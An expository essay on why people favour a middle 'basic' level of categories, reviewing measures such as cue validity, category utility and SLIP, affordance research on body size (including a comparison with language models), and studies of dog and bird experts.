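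Murphy is right that a middle-level advantage does not depend on distinctive parts, since one appeared in his experiments without them. Those experiments do not rule out that parts may have special weight in ordinary life, where people have years to learn what things are for. He also chose not to test whether parts matter more than other attributes, because nobody knows how to make a part and a colour equally noticeable.

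### Do people look for parts?

Murphy himself suggested that the preference for parts may arise in perception, before any concept forms. Vision may pick out parts and pass them on to a learning process that treats all attributes alike. Biederman and Ju found that people identify familiar objects as quickly from line drawings as from colour photographs, which seems to favour shape and parts over surfaces. Murphy replied that the surfaces of everyday objects are rarely a reliable guide to what they are, and that if every telephone had bright green stripes, people might well use the stripes to identify telephones.

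Davitt, Cristino and colleagues (2013), in *Shape Information Mediating Basic- and Subordinate-Level Object Recognition*, recorded where people looked while classifying unfamiliar solid objects. The objects came in six families, each with its own arrangement of parts, and the six members of a family differed only in proportions and cross-section. Twelve students learned to recognise families and another 12 learned to recognise individual objects, each training for three hours. Both groups then judged whether pairs of objects matched.

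Both groups looked more at the boundaries between parts, and more where the outline curves inwards than where it bulges. Inward curves often mark where one part joins another. Their eyes jumped an average of 2.30 degrees of visual angle for families and 3.64 for individuals. Davitt and colleagues suggest that nearby relations between parts are enough to identify a family, whereas comparing the proportions of two individuals requires looking across the whole object.

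So people seem to look at part boundaries at both levels, and this habit cannot by itself explain why they prefer one level. The study also cannot show that basic-level categories must differ in parts, because the experimenters defined the families by their parts. The two groups were about equally fast and accurate, so the families had no measurable advantage.

If parts are central to the basic level, they should matter when young children first form basic-level categories. But Kimchi (1993), in *Basic-level categorization and part-whole perception in children*, notes a prevailing claim that young children do not attend to parts and treat objects as undivided wholes. If so, a child who groups chairs together might rely on the overall shape that the parts produce, without breaking it down into those parts.

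### Parts for hands and for sitters

Even if parts cluster in the world, an observer has to recognise them as parts. *Perceptual influence of elementary three-dimensional geometry* points out that infants older than about three months will grasp a toy hammer by its head or its handle but not where the two meet. They do this before they know what either part is for, which suggests that geometry alone is enough to identify some parts. Schyns and Murphy, in *The Ontogeny of Transformable Part Representations in Object Concepts*, argue that perceptual information does not simply supply the parts, so people may have to learn some of them.

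Whether a flat surface on four legs is a seat or a table top depends on the sitter as well as the surface's geometry, as in Gibson's example. An observer that never sits could still tell most chairs from tables because chairs have backs, but it would have little reason to distinguish a stool from a small table of the same height.

The body can also determine which parts count as the same. Tversky and Hemenway included beanbag chairs among their ten kinds of chair, and the median chair part belonged to only 5.5 of the ten, while the median table part belonged to nine of the ten kinds of table. A beanbag has no legs or separate back, but it clearly resembles a dining chair in that a person can sit on it.

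Not every part depends on a human user in this way. Tversky and Hemenway stressed that a tree's leaves and trunk have different functions for the tree, as an elephant's legs and trunk do for the elephant. Parts were more common in the lists at the level of *bird* and *tree* than above or below it, and human design cannot explain this because people did not make wings, beaks, fins or bark to fit their bodies. Perception still affects which parts people mention. In Murphy's reading, such lists generally leave out internal organs such as hearts and kidneys, which birds and cats share but people seldom see.

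## Can statistics alone pick out the middle level?

If Murphy is right that basic-level categories only have to be informative and distinctive, a formula that weighs these two properties should find the basic level from a list of objects and their attributes, without referring to the human body. Psychologists, who usually call the attributes *features*, have proposed several such formulas.

### Two simple measures and their product

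*Cue validity* is the probability that an object belongs to a category given that it has a feature, written P(c|f). Rosch and colleagues suggested in 1976 that it is highest for basic-level categories. Murphy objected in 1982 that cue validity can never fall as a category gets broader. Every bird with wings is also an animal with wings, so P(animal|wings) is at least as high as P(bird|wings). Rosch avoided this result in 1978 by adding up cue validities only for attributes that a category's members share, and superordinate categories have few of those.

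*Category validity* is the reverse, the probability that a member of the category has the feature, or P(f|c). It is generally highest for the narrowest category, because the members of narrow categories vary least. Robins are more likely to be able to fly than birds in general are, since some birds, such as penguins, cannot.

The psychologist G. V. Jones proposed in 1983 to multiply the two. For example, suppose there are 100 animals, of which 20 are birds and five of those birds are robins. All the robins can fly, as can 13 of the other birds and two bats, which makes 20 flying animals. The feature "can fly" then has these values:

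| Category | Cue validity | Category validity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 5/20 = 0.25 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Bird | 18/20 = 0.90 | 18/20 = 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Animal | 20/20 = 1.00 | 20/100 = 0.20 | 0.20 |

Jones assigned each feature to the category with the highest product, so "can fly" goes to *bird*. A category's *feature possession* score is the number of features assigned to it, and the level with the highest scores should be basic.

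Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, thought Jones's idea promising but its details arbitrary. They objected that Jones had no argument for multiplying the two probabilities rather than combining them in some other way, and that it was unclear why a feature should count in favour of only one category.

### Category utility

Corter and Gluck instead started from the purpose of categories. They proposed that a category is useful to the extent that knowing an object belongs to it helps a person predict the object's features, and they expressed this idea as a guessing game.

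Suppose a feature occurs in a proportion P(f) of all objects, and someone has to guess whether an unseen object has it. People in such experiments tend to match their guesses to the frequencies, so they guess "yes" with probability P(f). The object has the feature with the same probability, so the chance of correctly guessing that it is there is P(f) × P(f), or P(f)². If the person learns that the object belongs to category c, the same reasoning gives P(f|c)². The gain is the difference between the two, and the person only gets it when the object is a member of c, which happens with probability P(c). Adding up over all features gives the *category utility* of c:

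CU(c) = P(c) × Σ [P(f|c)² − P(f)²]

In Corter and Gluck's newspaper example, a third of newspapers are tabloids, all newspapers use black ink, and 90% of tabloids have a picture on the cover, compared with 60% of all newspapers. The utility of *tabloid* is then 0.33 × [(1 − 1) + (0.81 − 0.36)], or about 0.15. Black ink contributes nothing, even though its category validity is perfect, because one could predict it without knowing that the newspaper is a tabloid.

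Someone who always guessed the likelier outcome would be right more often than someone who matched guesses to frequencies. Corter and Gluck used matching because people do behave this way, so their formula already includes a fact about human psychology. This may not matter much, since Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, found that other guessing strategies hardly changed the ranking of categories.

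Their earlier paper also connects the measure to information theory, where the uncertainty of an attribute F, such as eye colour, is

H(F) = −Σ P(f) log P(f)

This is zero when one value is certain and highest when all values are equally likely. The sum of the squared probabilities behaves in the opposite way, so replacing each square in the formula with P log P changes little. If one also counts what a person learns from hearing that an object is *not* in the category, the expected drop in uncertainty is

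I(C;F) = H(F) − [P(c) H(F|c) + P(not c) H(F|not c)]

This is the *mutual information* between category membership and the attribute, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

### The same objects with three feature lists

A constructed example with eight equally common objects shows how category utility behaves. The objects form two broad categories of four, each of which divides into two middle categories of two, and each object is also its own narrow category. Every category has some distinctive features, which all its members have and no other object has.

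Suppose first that each broad category has one distinctive feature, each middle category four and each object one. There are then 2 + 16 + 8 = 26 features, and the sum of P(f)² over all of them is

2 × (1/2)² + 16 × (1/4)² + 8 × (1/8)² = 1.625

A member of a middle category always has one broad feature and four middle ones, and it has each of two narrow features with probability 1/2. The sum of P(f|c)² is therefore 1 + 4 + 2 × (1/2)² = 5.5, and the category's utility is 1/4 × (5.5 − 1.625), or about 0.97. The table gives the results for this list and two others.

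| Distinctive features per category (broad / middle / narrow) | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 4 / 1 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| 4 / 1 / 1 | 1.19 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| 1 / 1 / 20 | 1.63 | 2.19 | 2.34 |

The formula gives the middle level with the first feature list, the broad level with the second and the narrow level with the third. The objects and their nesting are the same each time, so the result depends on which feature list someone supplies. All three lists could be accurate. They might come from observers with different senses, or from one observer who looked more closely the third time.

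If each category at the other two levels has one distinctive feature, the narrow level scores higher than the middle level only when each object has more than ten distinctive features of its own.

The result also depends on averaging over the categories at each level. If we add up the utilities in the first row instead, the totals are 2 × 0.81, or about 1.6, for the broad level, 3.9 for the middle level and 4.4 for the narrow level. The narrow level's total will always be at least as high as the others, because dividing categories further never makes a person's predictions worse. Mutual information between the features and a whole set of categories also never falls when categories are divided. The middle level can score highest only if the measure penalizes extra categories, as averaging does.

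Rosch's principle of cognitive economy holds that categories should provide the most information for the least effort. But that effort depends on the observer, not on the chairs or birds. An observer that could store and search many more categories with little effort would have less reason to stop at *chair*, even if it perceived the same features.

### How well it predicts the basic level

Corter and Gluck tested category utility on three of the 1976 taxonomies (fruit, furniture and musical instruments), using the judge-corrected attribute lists. Average category utility was highest at the basic level in all three. In the furniture taxonomy, for example, it was 1.54 at the basic level and 0.84 at the subordinate level. Each of the nine basic-level categories also had a higher value than its superordinate and its subordinates.

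Beating the superordinate meant little, however, because the furniture calculation included nothing but furniture. Learning that something was furniture therefore told a person nothing, and the category's utility had to be zero. Corter and Gluck recognised this and gave each taxonomy a second superordinate for comparison, which had the same structure as the original but shared no features with it. Category utility then picked out only five of the nine basic-level categories. These were guitar, piano and all three kinds of furniture. *Musical instrument* scored higher than *drum*, and *fruit* scored higher than apples, peaches and grapes. When the two superordinates were allowed to share two features, apples and peaches again scored higher than *fruit*, although only the comparison category had changed.

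Experiments with invented objects are a better test, because the experimenters decide which features each category has before anyone learns its name. Murphy and Smith taught people names at three levels for drawings of fictitious tools. Hoffmann and Ziessler made three hierarchies of simple drawings, which differed in the level at which members had most in common. In both studies, people then judged as quickly as they could whether a name matched a picture.

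| Hierarchy | CU, lowest level | CU, middle level | CU, top level | Fastest level for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious tools | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.31 | Middle |
| Drawings, first hierarchy | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 | Top |
| Drawings, second hierarchy | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.13 | Middle |
| Drawings, third hierarchy | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 | Lowest |

Corter and Gluck count this as four out of four, with one tie. The 1985 mutual information version broke the tie and gave the right order of speeds in all three hierarchies of drawings. Cue validity was always highest at the top level, as expected.

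These results are good evidence that the distribution of features can determine which level people prefer. The people in Hoffmann and Ziessler's three groups had the same kind of body, yet they were fastest at the top, middle or lowest level depending on the drawings. They only looked at the drawings and named them, so the results cannot show what happens when the distribution of features favours one level and people's use of the objects favours another.

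Jones's measure did worse in this comparison, partly because Corter and Gluck compared each feature's products along only one branch, such as Macintosh apple, apple and fruit. Their scores for the three levels of fruit add up to 25, the total number of features on the list. When they scored the apple branch, they must therefore have assigned features found only on peaches to *fruit*, which inflated the superordinate's score. *Debunking the Basic Level* (Gosselin and Schyns, 1997) compared each feature across all the categories, so a peach's features were assigned to *peach*, and the measure did much better.

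They took eight experiments with three levels each and checked whether a measure ranked each level correctly for speed. Feature possession ranked 20 of the 24 levels correctly, and category utility ranked 12. This test is stricter than identifying only the fastest level, which category utility did in five of the eight experiments. For Murphy's plain tool drawings, category utility was 0.45 at the lowest level, 0.78 at the middle and 0.69 at the top. People were fastest at the middle level, as these values predict, but they were slower at the top than at the lowest level. When Murphy added colour and texture to the middle level, the values became 0.64, 1.16 and 0.94, and their order matched the order of people's speeds. The orders also matched when he added features at the top.

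Gosselin and Schyns argued that category utility is strongly biased against narrow categories. For it to fit results from dog and bird experts, who list more features for narrow categories than novices do, each narrow category would have needed 29 more features.

Corter and Gluck called it naive to expect category utility to predict how easily people learn categories in every situation. Category utility gives all features equal weight, though people notice some more than others. It also adds features up as if they were independent, so listing both "has a seat" and "you sit on it" for a chair counts twice, even if the two always go together.

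### Counting the tests

Category utility concerns what people learn once they know an object's category. It leaves out how hard the category is to identify, which should affect how quickly people can confirm a name. In *The Determinants of Basic-Level Performance*, Gosselin and Schyns (2000) built a model around that difficulty, called SLIP (Strategy Length and Internal Practicability).

Their example is finding your pink Porsche in a car park that also has a pink Toyota and a lime Porsche. You have to check both colour and shape, so the *strategy length* is two. If your car also had the only roof rack in the car park, one test would be enough. *Practicability* is how easy each test is. A test is easier when any one of several features would be enough, and harder when the feature could be in many different places.

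The model assumes an ideal categoriser that makes as few tests as possible, but whose attention sometimes slips to a random feature. The chance that one attempt completes a test is

ψ = C(1 − S) + C × S × R

S is the probability of a slip, set to one half. C is the chance of looking for the feature in the right place, and R is the proportion of the object's features that would each be enough to decide the test. If a strategy needs n equally practicable tests, the average number of attempts is n/ψ, where ψ is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

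The objects were chains of simple solid shapes on a computer screen. Suppose one shape in a chain of four identifies the category and can be in either of two places. Then C = 1/2 and R = 1/4, so ψ = 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.3125, and a person needs 3.2 attempts on average. If it takes two such shapes to identify the category, the average is 6.4. If any one of three shapes is enough, R rises to 3/4 and the average falls to about 2.3.

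Students at the University of Glasgow memorised names and defining shapes for categories at two levels, then confirmed names for objects. In the first experiment, one group needed one test for broad categories and two for narrow ones, while the other group needed two for broad and one for narrow. Both groups were faster where one test was enough, averaging 922 milliseconds compared with 1,248. Category utility was higher for the broad categories in both groups, so it wrongly predicted that the second group would be faster with them. In the second experiment, every category needed one test, and students were faster when any of three shapes would do (700 milliseconds) than when only one would (781).

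In the third experiment, the researchers changed which level was faster. When both levels were equally easy, students took 672 milliseconds for narrow categories and 680 for broad ones. When broad categories needed a second test, narrow ones were faster, at 920 milliseconds against 1,058. The researchers then also let the shape that defined a narrow category appear in any of four places, and broad categories became faster, at 775 milliseconds against 928.

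SLIP predicted the right pattern in all seven comparisons across the three experiments, while feature possession did so in five and category utility in four. Gosselin and Schyns had designed the objects to separate their model's two factors, so we should expect it to do well on them. They also compared it with the results of 22 earlier experiments, but noted that most of these found the same order of speeds, with the middle level fastest, then the top, then the lowest. A model that always predicted that order would be right 58% of the time without using any information about the objects. *Why Do We SLIP to the Basic Level?*, Gosselin's doctoral thesis (2000), extended the tests to naming.

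These experiments do not refute category utility as an account of why people have the categories they do, because how quickly people recognise a category need not match how much it tells them. SLIP also depends on the feature list, since its shortest strategy can use only features the observer can test. Someone who could not see colour could not tell the pink Porsche from the lime one unless the cars differed in some other way.

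### Mutual information as a goal of learning

All these measures compare existing categories. A *rational* account tries to explain how a learner forms categories, by working out what a mind should do to achieve a goal given its environment and limits. MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026), in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, propose that people learn categories that have as much mutual information as possible with the features of their experiences, and arrange these categories in a hierarchy.

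They built this into Cobweb, a program Douglas Fisher designed in 1987 around category utility. Cobweb receives objects one at a time and sorts each into a tree of categories. At each branch it can put the object in an existing category, start a new one, merge two categories or split one. The 2026 version chooses whichever option gives the highest mutual information. To predict a missing feature, it combines predictions from up to 100 categories that best fit the object.

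MacLellan and colleagues compared the program with human results from three older studies:

- In Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth's study (1977), people sorted descriptions of fictional individuals into clubs. Like them, the program was best at classifying the most typical member of each club, even though it had never seen that member in training.
- Medin and Schaffer (1978) used figures that varied in form, size, colour and position. In their first experiment, the program's ranking of the figures had a correlation of 0.95 with people's, compared with 0.91 for an earlier rational model.
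- In Smith and Minda's study (1998), people learned two categories of six-letter nonsense words. Like them, the program got the exceptions wrong at first and learned them later.

None of these studies taught people names at several levels of a hierarchy, so they cannot show whether the program would favor a middle level. Each study also used a different value for the program's smoothing parameter. This parameter reduces the program's confidence in categories with few members, and it seems to serve part of the purpose that averaging serves in category utility. With a value below 0.6, the program learned the exceptions in Smith and Minda's study immediately, unlike people. The researchers have yet to test whether the hierarchy and the mutual information each matter. Like the other measures, the program needs a feature list to start.

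### Features that presuppose people

The world-structure explanation therefore depends on where the feature list comes from. Rosch's doubt about attributes such as "seat" and "you eat on it", which seem to depend on what people already know, applies to these lists too. She added that people may redefine attributes to make their existing categories look as distinct as possible.

Corter and Gluck's results for fruit, furniture and instruments may be partly circular. The feature lists came from students who already had the category *chair*, which could have led them to list features that make *chair* look like a good category. This problem does not affect the results for invented tools and drawings, whose features the experimenters chose, or the finding that the outlines of real chairs overlap.

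Observers other than humans may be able to detect a feature that has a human name. A creature that never sits could detect a seat, and a measurement could replace "large". "You eat on it" is harder, but an observer that never eats could still watch people eating at tables. Rosch held that wings and feathers occur together in the perceived world, even if perceivers partly construct their attributes. But she made the similar claim about chairs and sitting only for an actor with the motor programmes for sitting.

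So an observer with a different body would probably detect some of the features on the human list and miss others. Suppose the first list in the constructed example describes human perception, with four distinctive features for each middle category, and another observer detects everything on it except some of those four. If the observer misses two, the middle level still has the higher utility, at 0.59 against 0.56 for the broad level. If it misses three, the broad level is higher, at 0.44 against 0.41. The observer might also detect features that people miss, which could move the preferred level in either direction.

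Rosch's doubt therefore counts only against the strongest form of the world-structure explanation, according to which any observer would share our categories. Observers that detect enough of the same features could still agree on categories.

Rosch wanted a starting point that came before attributes, so she studied the events in which people use objects. She asked students in a seminar to list what they had done on a particular day. They listed events such as making coffee or taking a shower, never anything as small as picking up the toothpaste tube or as large as getting out of the house in the morning. The names of these events went best with superordinate categories, as in getting dressed in *clothes*. Describing the steps within an event required basic-level categories, such as the trousers, sweater and shoes people put on, or the eggs they cook in a frying pan. Rosch considered this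 work highly tentative, but it suggests that the features on the human list, and perhaps the level itself, come partly from what people do with objects.

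## Do action possibilities fixed by the body define categories?

If the features people list for objects come partly from what people do with those objects, perhaps the possible actions define the categories directly. On this proposal, a chair is whatever a body like ours can sit on, and a creature with a different body would have different categories. The proposal relies on Gibson's idea of an affordance, although he did not think affordances sort objects into named classes.

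### Seeing what a thing is good for

Gibson argued that people normally notice what an object affords, and attend to its separate qualities, such as colour, texture and shape, only when an experiment requires it. Orthodox psychology at the time held that people perceive an object by distinguishing those qualities. Gibson also thought that infants notice what a thing affords before they notice its colour or form.

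Like seats, other affordances depend on the animal's body. A pond can support a water bug but not a person. A person can grasp an object if it has opposite surfaces closer together than the span of a hand. A person can therefore grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one, and large objects need handles to be grasped.

An object's affordances do not depend on what the observer wants at the time. The psychologist Kurt Koffka had argued that a postbox attracts a person only when they have a letter to send. Gibson replied that it affords mailing whether or not anyone needs to send a letter. But he added that it does so for "a letter-writing human in a community with a postal system". Without a postal service, someone with ordinary hands could push an envelope through the slot but could not mail it. So a suitable body is not always enough to create an affordance.

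Gibson called affordances neither objective nor subjective, or both, and later writers disagreed about what this meant. Michael Turvey defined them as dispositional properties of the environment. Solubility is a disposition, for example, because a sugar cube is soluble even if it never gets wet. *Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System* (2003) argues that this definition is problematic and may make it harder to explain how people perceive affordances directly. It assigns affordances to the animal and environment together. That year, the philosopher Anthony Chemero defined them as relations between an animal's abilities and features of its environment.

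This dispute matters less for categories than it may seem. If being a seat is a disposition of a ledge, an observer that never sits could discover it, just as a chemist can discover that sugar is soluble. If it is a relation between the ledge and a sitter, the observer could discover it by studying both. On either view, the observer may have no reason to care whether something is a seat.

### Stairs measured in legs

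According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the first published experiments on affordances were about climbing stairs. In *Perceiving affordances* (1984), Warren varied step height relative to people's leg length. A biomechanical model predicted where people would draw the line between "climbable" and "unclimbable" stairs, and the step height they preferred by eye matched the one that takes the least energy to climb. Warren hypothesized that such limits and optimal points provide a natural basis for perceptual categories.

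*Climbability*, a page from the University of Oklahoma Health Sciences Center, gives the limit on step height as 88% of leg length, where leg length is standing height minus sitting height. The page describes the judgments as about sitting, but Warren's experiments were about climbing. The limit would be 66 cm for someone with 75 cm legs and about 79 cm for someone with 90 cm legs, so a 72 cm step would be too high only for the person with shorter legs.

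Such ratios are not always comparable between studies because, as Franchak and Adolph (2014) point out, researchers define the critical point in different ways. Some use the smallest doorway a person can get through, and others use the highest barrier that makes a person duck. Someone may duck under a barrier they could have walked under upright.

Mark's 1987 study extended this work to sitting and considered eye height as the measure. This can work without the observer knowing any size in centimetres. Suppose a person with eye height E stands on level ground at distance d from a ledge of height h. Their line of sight to the foot of the ledge slopes down at an angle α, and their line of sight to its top edge at a smaller angle β:

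tan α = E/d

tan β = (E − h)/d

Dividing the second by the first removes the distance and gives

h/E = 1 − tan β / tan α

For a person with an eye height of 160 cm who stands 200 cm from a 40 cm ledge, the tangents of the angles from eye level down to the ledge's base and top are 0.8 and 0.6, so the ledge is a quarter of their eye height. For a child with an eye height of 80 cm, it is half. To tell whether the ledge would make a seat, each also needs to know the ratio of their knee height to their eye height. *Guiding locomotion in complex, dynamic environments* makes the same point about walking around moving obstacles, for which people need to know only the ratio of their body width to their eye height. They can learn this ratio by moving about. Mark found that people quickly adapt their judgments when their abilities to act change.

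People can also judge what other bodies can do. In *Perception of affordances from dynamic displays*, observers watched moving displays of tall and short people and judged the highest seat each could use and the seat height each would prefer. The judgments ordered the tall and short people correctly only when the researchers scaled the judgments by the leg length of the person on display, not the observer's.

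This ability helps to explain why people share a vocabulary even though affordances vary with body size. A toddler may be unable to climb onto a dining chair, and a short person may find a bar stool too high, but they use the same names for these objects as tall adults do. If categories followed each person's own affordances, their boundaries would shift as children grew. People could instead base their categories on what an object affords a typical adult, but an observer with a very different body could learn that too, by watching adults.

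### A boundary near body size

In *Body size as a metric for the affordable world*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the actions that objects allow change gradually with size or shift abruptly at some point. They showed 528 people in China pictures of objects, nine at a time, and asked which ones allowed a certain action, such as sitting. The study covered 14 actions and 24 inanimate objects, ranging from an apple to an airplane. For each object, the researchers calculated the percentage of people who chose it for each action. For example, 88% said a hammer could be grasped. They then sorted the objects into seven ranks by size, averaged the percentages within each rank, and calculated how strongly these averages correlated between neighbouring ranks.

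The correlation dropped to about zero between objects averaging 77 cm along the diagonal and objects averaging 146 cm, and was above 0.45 on either side of that gap. Smaller objects mostly allowed actions with the hands, such as grasping and throwing, and larger ones mostly allowed actions with the whole body, such as sitting and standing. The drop was clear relative to the smaller objects but only just significant relative to the larger ones (p = 0.048, one-sided).

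Comparing individual objects put the boundary at about 104 cm. The reported 95% confidence interval, 105 to 130 cm, excludes this figure, which suggests a misprint. The 104 cm boundary is well below the adult heights of 140 to 180 cm that Feng and colleagues cite, so it matches human body size only loosely. The boundary may also depend on the actions they chose, since a longer list with more tool-use or climbing actions might have produced a different pattern.

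To test whether body size causes the boundary, they asked other people to answer as if they were the size of a cat or an elephant. They excluded anyone who imagined being between 100 and 200 cm tall, which left 100 people. The boundary moved down by one size rank for the imagined cats (average height 42 cm) and seemed to move up for the imagined elephants (450 cm). Neither comparison was significant (p = 0.099 and 0.069).

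Feng and colleagues regard this as causal evidence. People did change their answers when they considered a different body, but they may have reasoned about what a cat could do without perceiving the objects differently. Feng and colleagues accept that concepts influence judgments of affordances, and they count this against Gibson's claim that people perceive affordances directly.

### The same boundary in a language model

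They also gave the task to four language models, using the objects' names in place of the pictures. ChatGPT, running on either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, showed a dip at the same sizes as people did, though a smaller one. To measure the dip, Feng and colleagues averaged the correlations on either side and subtracted the correlation at the gap:

dip = (r before + r after)/2 − r at the gap

For example, if the neighbouring correlations were both 0.5 and the correlation at the gap were zero, the dip would be 0.5. The observed dip was significant for people (p = 0.015) and GPT-4 (p = 0.046), and marginal for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.061). Two older and smaller models, BERT and GPT-2, showed no reliable dip.

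Feng and colleagues suggest that the boundary appears once a model handles language well enough. But they asked ChatGPT the question directly, in 20 separate conversations, while for BERT and GPT-2 they measured how likely each model was to fill a blank with each object's name. The different methods could explain part of the difference in results.

ChatGPT gave answers organised around human body size although it has no body. It inherited this pattern from text written by people with human bodies, so the result does not show that a system would do the same without human influence. Feng and colleagues note that this could cause trouble if such a model controlled a robot or car of a different size, because it might still judge which actions are possible by the size of a human body.

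### Do large objects have affordances in the brain?

Feng and colleagues also scanned the brains of twelve people as they judged whether they could grasp, kick, lift or sit on a bottle, a football, a bed and a piano. The researchers compared brain activity when the action suited the object with activity when it did not, focusing on one region involved in recognising objects and another involved in using tools. Both regions responded differently to suitable and unsuitable actions for the bottle and football, but not for the bed and piano.

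*Body size as a metric for the affordable world* concluded that the brain represents affordances only for things within the body's size range, and that people treat larger things as part of the background. This fits poorly with the paper's own survey, in which people said that larger objects allow sitting and standing. The experiment used only two objects of each kind, so the result could also reflect a difference between small things and furniture, or between using the hands and sitting down. The editors of the journal eLife called the findings valuable but the evidence "incomplete and tentative". Other research on how the brain organises objects by size does not depend on this experiment.

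### Sitting does not make a chair

Even if the boundary is real, it is too broad to explain the basic level. It groups bottles with footballs and beds with pianos, and neither group has a common name. Single actions don't explain the basic level either. In one of the grids that Feng and colleagues used, the objects a person could sit on were a chair, a bed and a skateboard. Being something to sit on is neither sufficient nor necessary for being a chair, since people can sit on rocks and steps without calling them chairs, and they call a doll's-house chair a chair even though nobody can sit on it.

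One object can also have many affordances. Gibson's example was a stone, which could be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend, a hammer or part of a wall. These uses are all compatible, and none determines what the object is called. Gibson believed his theory freed psychology from the assumption that objects belong to fixed classes, each with its own common features and name.

A defender of the proposal could define each category by a set of actions instead of one. People can sit on a chair, lean back in it and carry it to a table, but they cannot carry a ledge or lean back on a stool. This works better, and it fits the 1976 finding that people describe many shared movements for chairs but few for furniture. However, a set of actions would not separate apples from peaches, which people eat in nearly the same way. It is also another list of features, so it would need something like category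 utility to determine which groups are best. The body would then affect which features are on the list but would not set the category boundaries alone.

Another option is to define a chair by what its maker intended. That explains why a broken chair is still a chair and a rock that is convenient to sit on is not. But it relies on the maker's purposes and the customs of a community as well as on the body, and it cannot explain categories of things that nobody made.

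### Bodies leave traces in the things people make

Stairs illustrate how artefacts come to fit bodies. Templer notes in *Stair Shape and Human Movement* that human gait keeps the dimensions of stairs within fairly narrow limits. An observer without legs could measure the stairs in a thousand buildings and find that their risers are nearly all about the same height, unlike the ledges on a hillside. It could recognise stairs as a distinct kind without knowing that anyone climbs them.

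With some knowledge of climbing, it could even estimate the size of the builders. If the most efficient riser were a quarter of leg length, for example, risers of 20 cm would suggest legs of about 80 cm. It could similarly estimate hand size from handles and knee height from seats.

If a system with no body formed the category *chair* or *stairs* from the shapes of objects alone, this would be only weak evidence against the shared-body explanation, because people had already designed those objects to fit the human body.

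Natural objects usually carry no such traces. *Micromégas*, an article about changes of body size in fiction, describes how a rock that Gulliver sees as a pebble is a boulder to the tiny Lilliputians. An observer could not tell from the rock which of them lived nearby.

Trees also had trunks and leaves long before anyone could climb them or cut them down. Gibson noted that a tree and a rock are both obstacles to someone walking past. This affordance gives no reason to put them in different categories. Someone gathering fruit or firewood would have more reason to separate them, but would be using a difference that already existed.

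Dogs are a less clean example, because people have bred them for work and company. They also differ from chairs in the actions they allow, since an animal can respond to whatever a person does to it. Feng and colleagues showed people pictures of a dog, a horse and a bird but left them out of the analysis for this reason, so their results don't show whether the boundary holds for animals. Still, people did not design dogs' four legs or muzzles to fit the human hand. If an observer without a body separated dogs from trees, and had not learned the distinction from people, it would most likely be because dogs and trees differ in ways it could detect.

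## Do people with similar bodies always use the same level?

People with similar bodies do not always favour the same level for the same thing. The favoured level changes with what people know, how unusual the object is, how long they have to look at it, how old they are and what the test asks them to do. Shared bodies therefore cannot be the only reason people agree on a basic level.

### Dog experts and bird experts

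Rosch and colleagues noticed in 1976 that one participant, an airplane mechanic, answered questions about airplanes quite differently from everyone else. They guessed that the basic level for a fish expert might be *trout* and *bass*. In *Object Categories and Expertise* (1991), Tanaka and Taylor tested this idea on 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts from local clubs, all with at least ten years of experience. Nobody was an expert in both, so each group could serve as the novices for the other group's animals.

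In the first experiment, the experts had two minutes per name to list the characteristics of animals, dogs, birds, four breeds of dog and four kinds of bird. Tanaka and Taylor counted a feature as new only if the person had not already listed it for a broader category. For example, "has wings" counted for *bird* but not for *robin*. Judges then sorted the features into behaviours, parts, and colours or sizes. The table shows the sum of the averages for these three types of feature.

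| Animals and listeners | New features, subordinate level | New features, basic level |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs, dog experts | 7.8 | 7.7 |
| Dogs, bird experts | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Birds, bird experts | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Birds, dog experts | 5.9 | 8.2 |

Novices showed the 1976 pattern, with most of the new features at the basic level. Experts listed about as many new features for each breed or species as at the basic level. Their extra knowledge was almost entirely about these narrower kinds, since they knew no more than novices about what all dogs or all birds have in common. Bird experts listed more behaviours for each species, such as where it lives, while dog experts listed more parts for each breed. Parts at this level usually came with a description, such as "floppy ears" rather than just "ears", as for *dog*.

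In the second experiment, mostly with the same people, the experts named 86 pictures as fast as they could, including four of dogs and four of birds. For animals outside their field, they used the basic-level name 76% of the time and the subordinate name 21% of the time. Tanaka and Taylor left out the few pictures whose subordinate names people didn't know, so a bird expert who said "dog" could usually have said "beagle". Within their field, experts used subordinate names 57% of the time on average, but bird experts did so for 74% of the birds and dog experts for only 40% of the dogs.

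People recruited through a birdwatching club may have guessed that the experimenters wanted to hear "cardinal". But they were no more likely to use a subordinate name for the last bird picture than for the first, so they did not seem to work this out during the test.

The third experiment measured how quickly people confirmed that a name matched a picture. The table shows average times in milliseconds.

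| Animals and participants | Subordinate | Basic | Superordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, dog experts | 608 | 630 | 753 |
| Dogs, bird experts | 731 | 638 | 665 |
| Birds, bird experts | 635 | 616 | 704 |
| Birds, dog experts | 824 | 737 | 826 |

Expertise removed the basic level's advantage over the subordinate level but did not reverse it. Experts rejected wrong subordinate names faster than wrong basic-level names, but Tanaka and Taylor gave this result little weight because the wrong basic-level names always came from outside the person's field.

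### Does expertise move the basic level?

Tanaka and Taylor denied that expertise moves the basic level. They pointed out that the 1976 paper defined the basic level as the *most inclusive* level at which things have similar shapes and people move in similar ways to use them. A dog expert knows more about collies than other people do, but dogs still look more like each other than like birds. In their view, experts only gain quicker access to the level below the basic one.

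Separating the basic level from what people say and recognise fastest keeps it fixed, but those are what the shared-body explanation was supposed to explain. If "basic level" instead means the level people prefer, then it had moved down a level for the birdwatchers when they named birds, although their bodies were like everyone else's.

The birdwatchers, not the dog experts, preferred subordinate names, even though dog experts handle, train, groom and breed their animals while birdwatchers mostly look at theirs. This makes it harder to defend the shared-body explanation by arguing that experts act differently from novices despite having similar anatomy, for example by using different movements to groom poodles and train collies. Tanaka and Taylor explain the difference by what each pursuit demands. Birdwatchers have to identify species quickly, whereas dog experts tend to work with one or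 two breeds, and only one of the dog experts in the naming experiment had worked with the breeds pictured. Their explanation is close to Brown's idea that people name things at the level that is useful to them.

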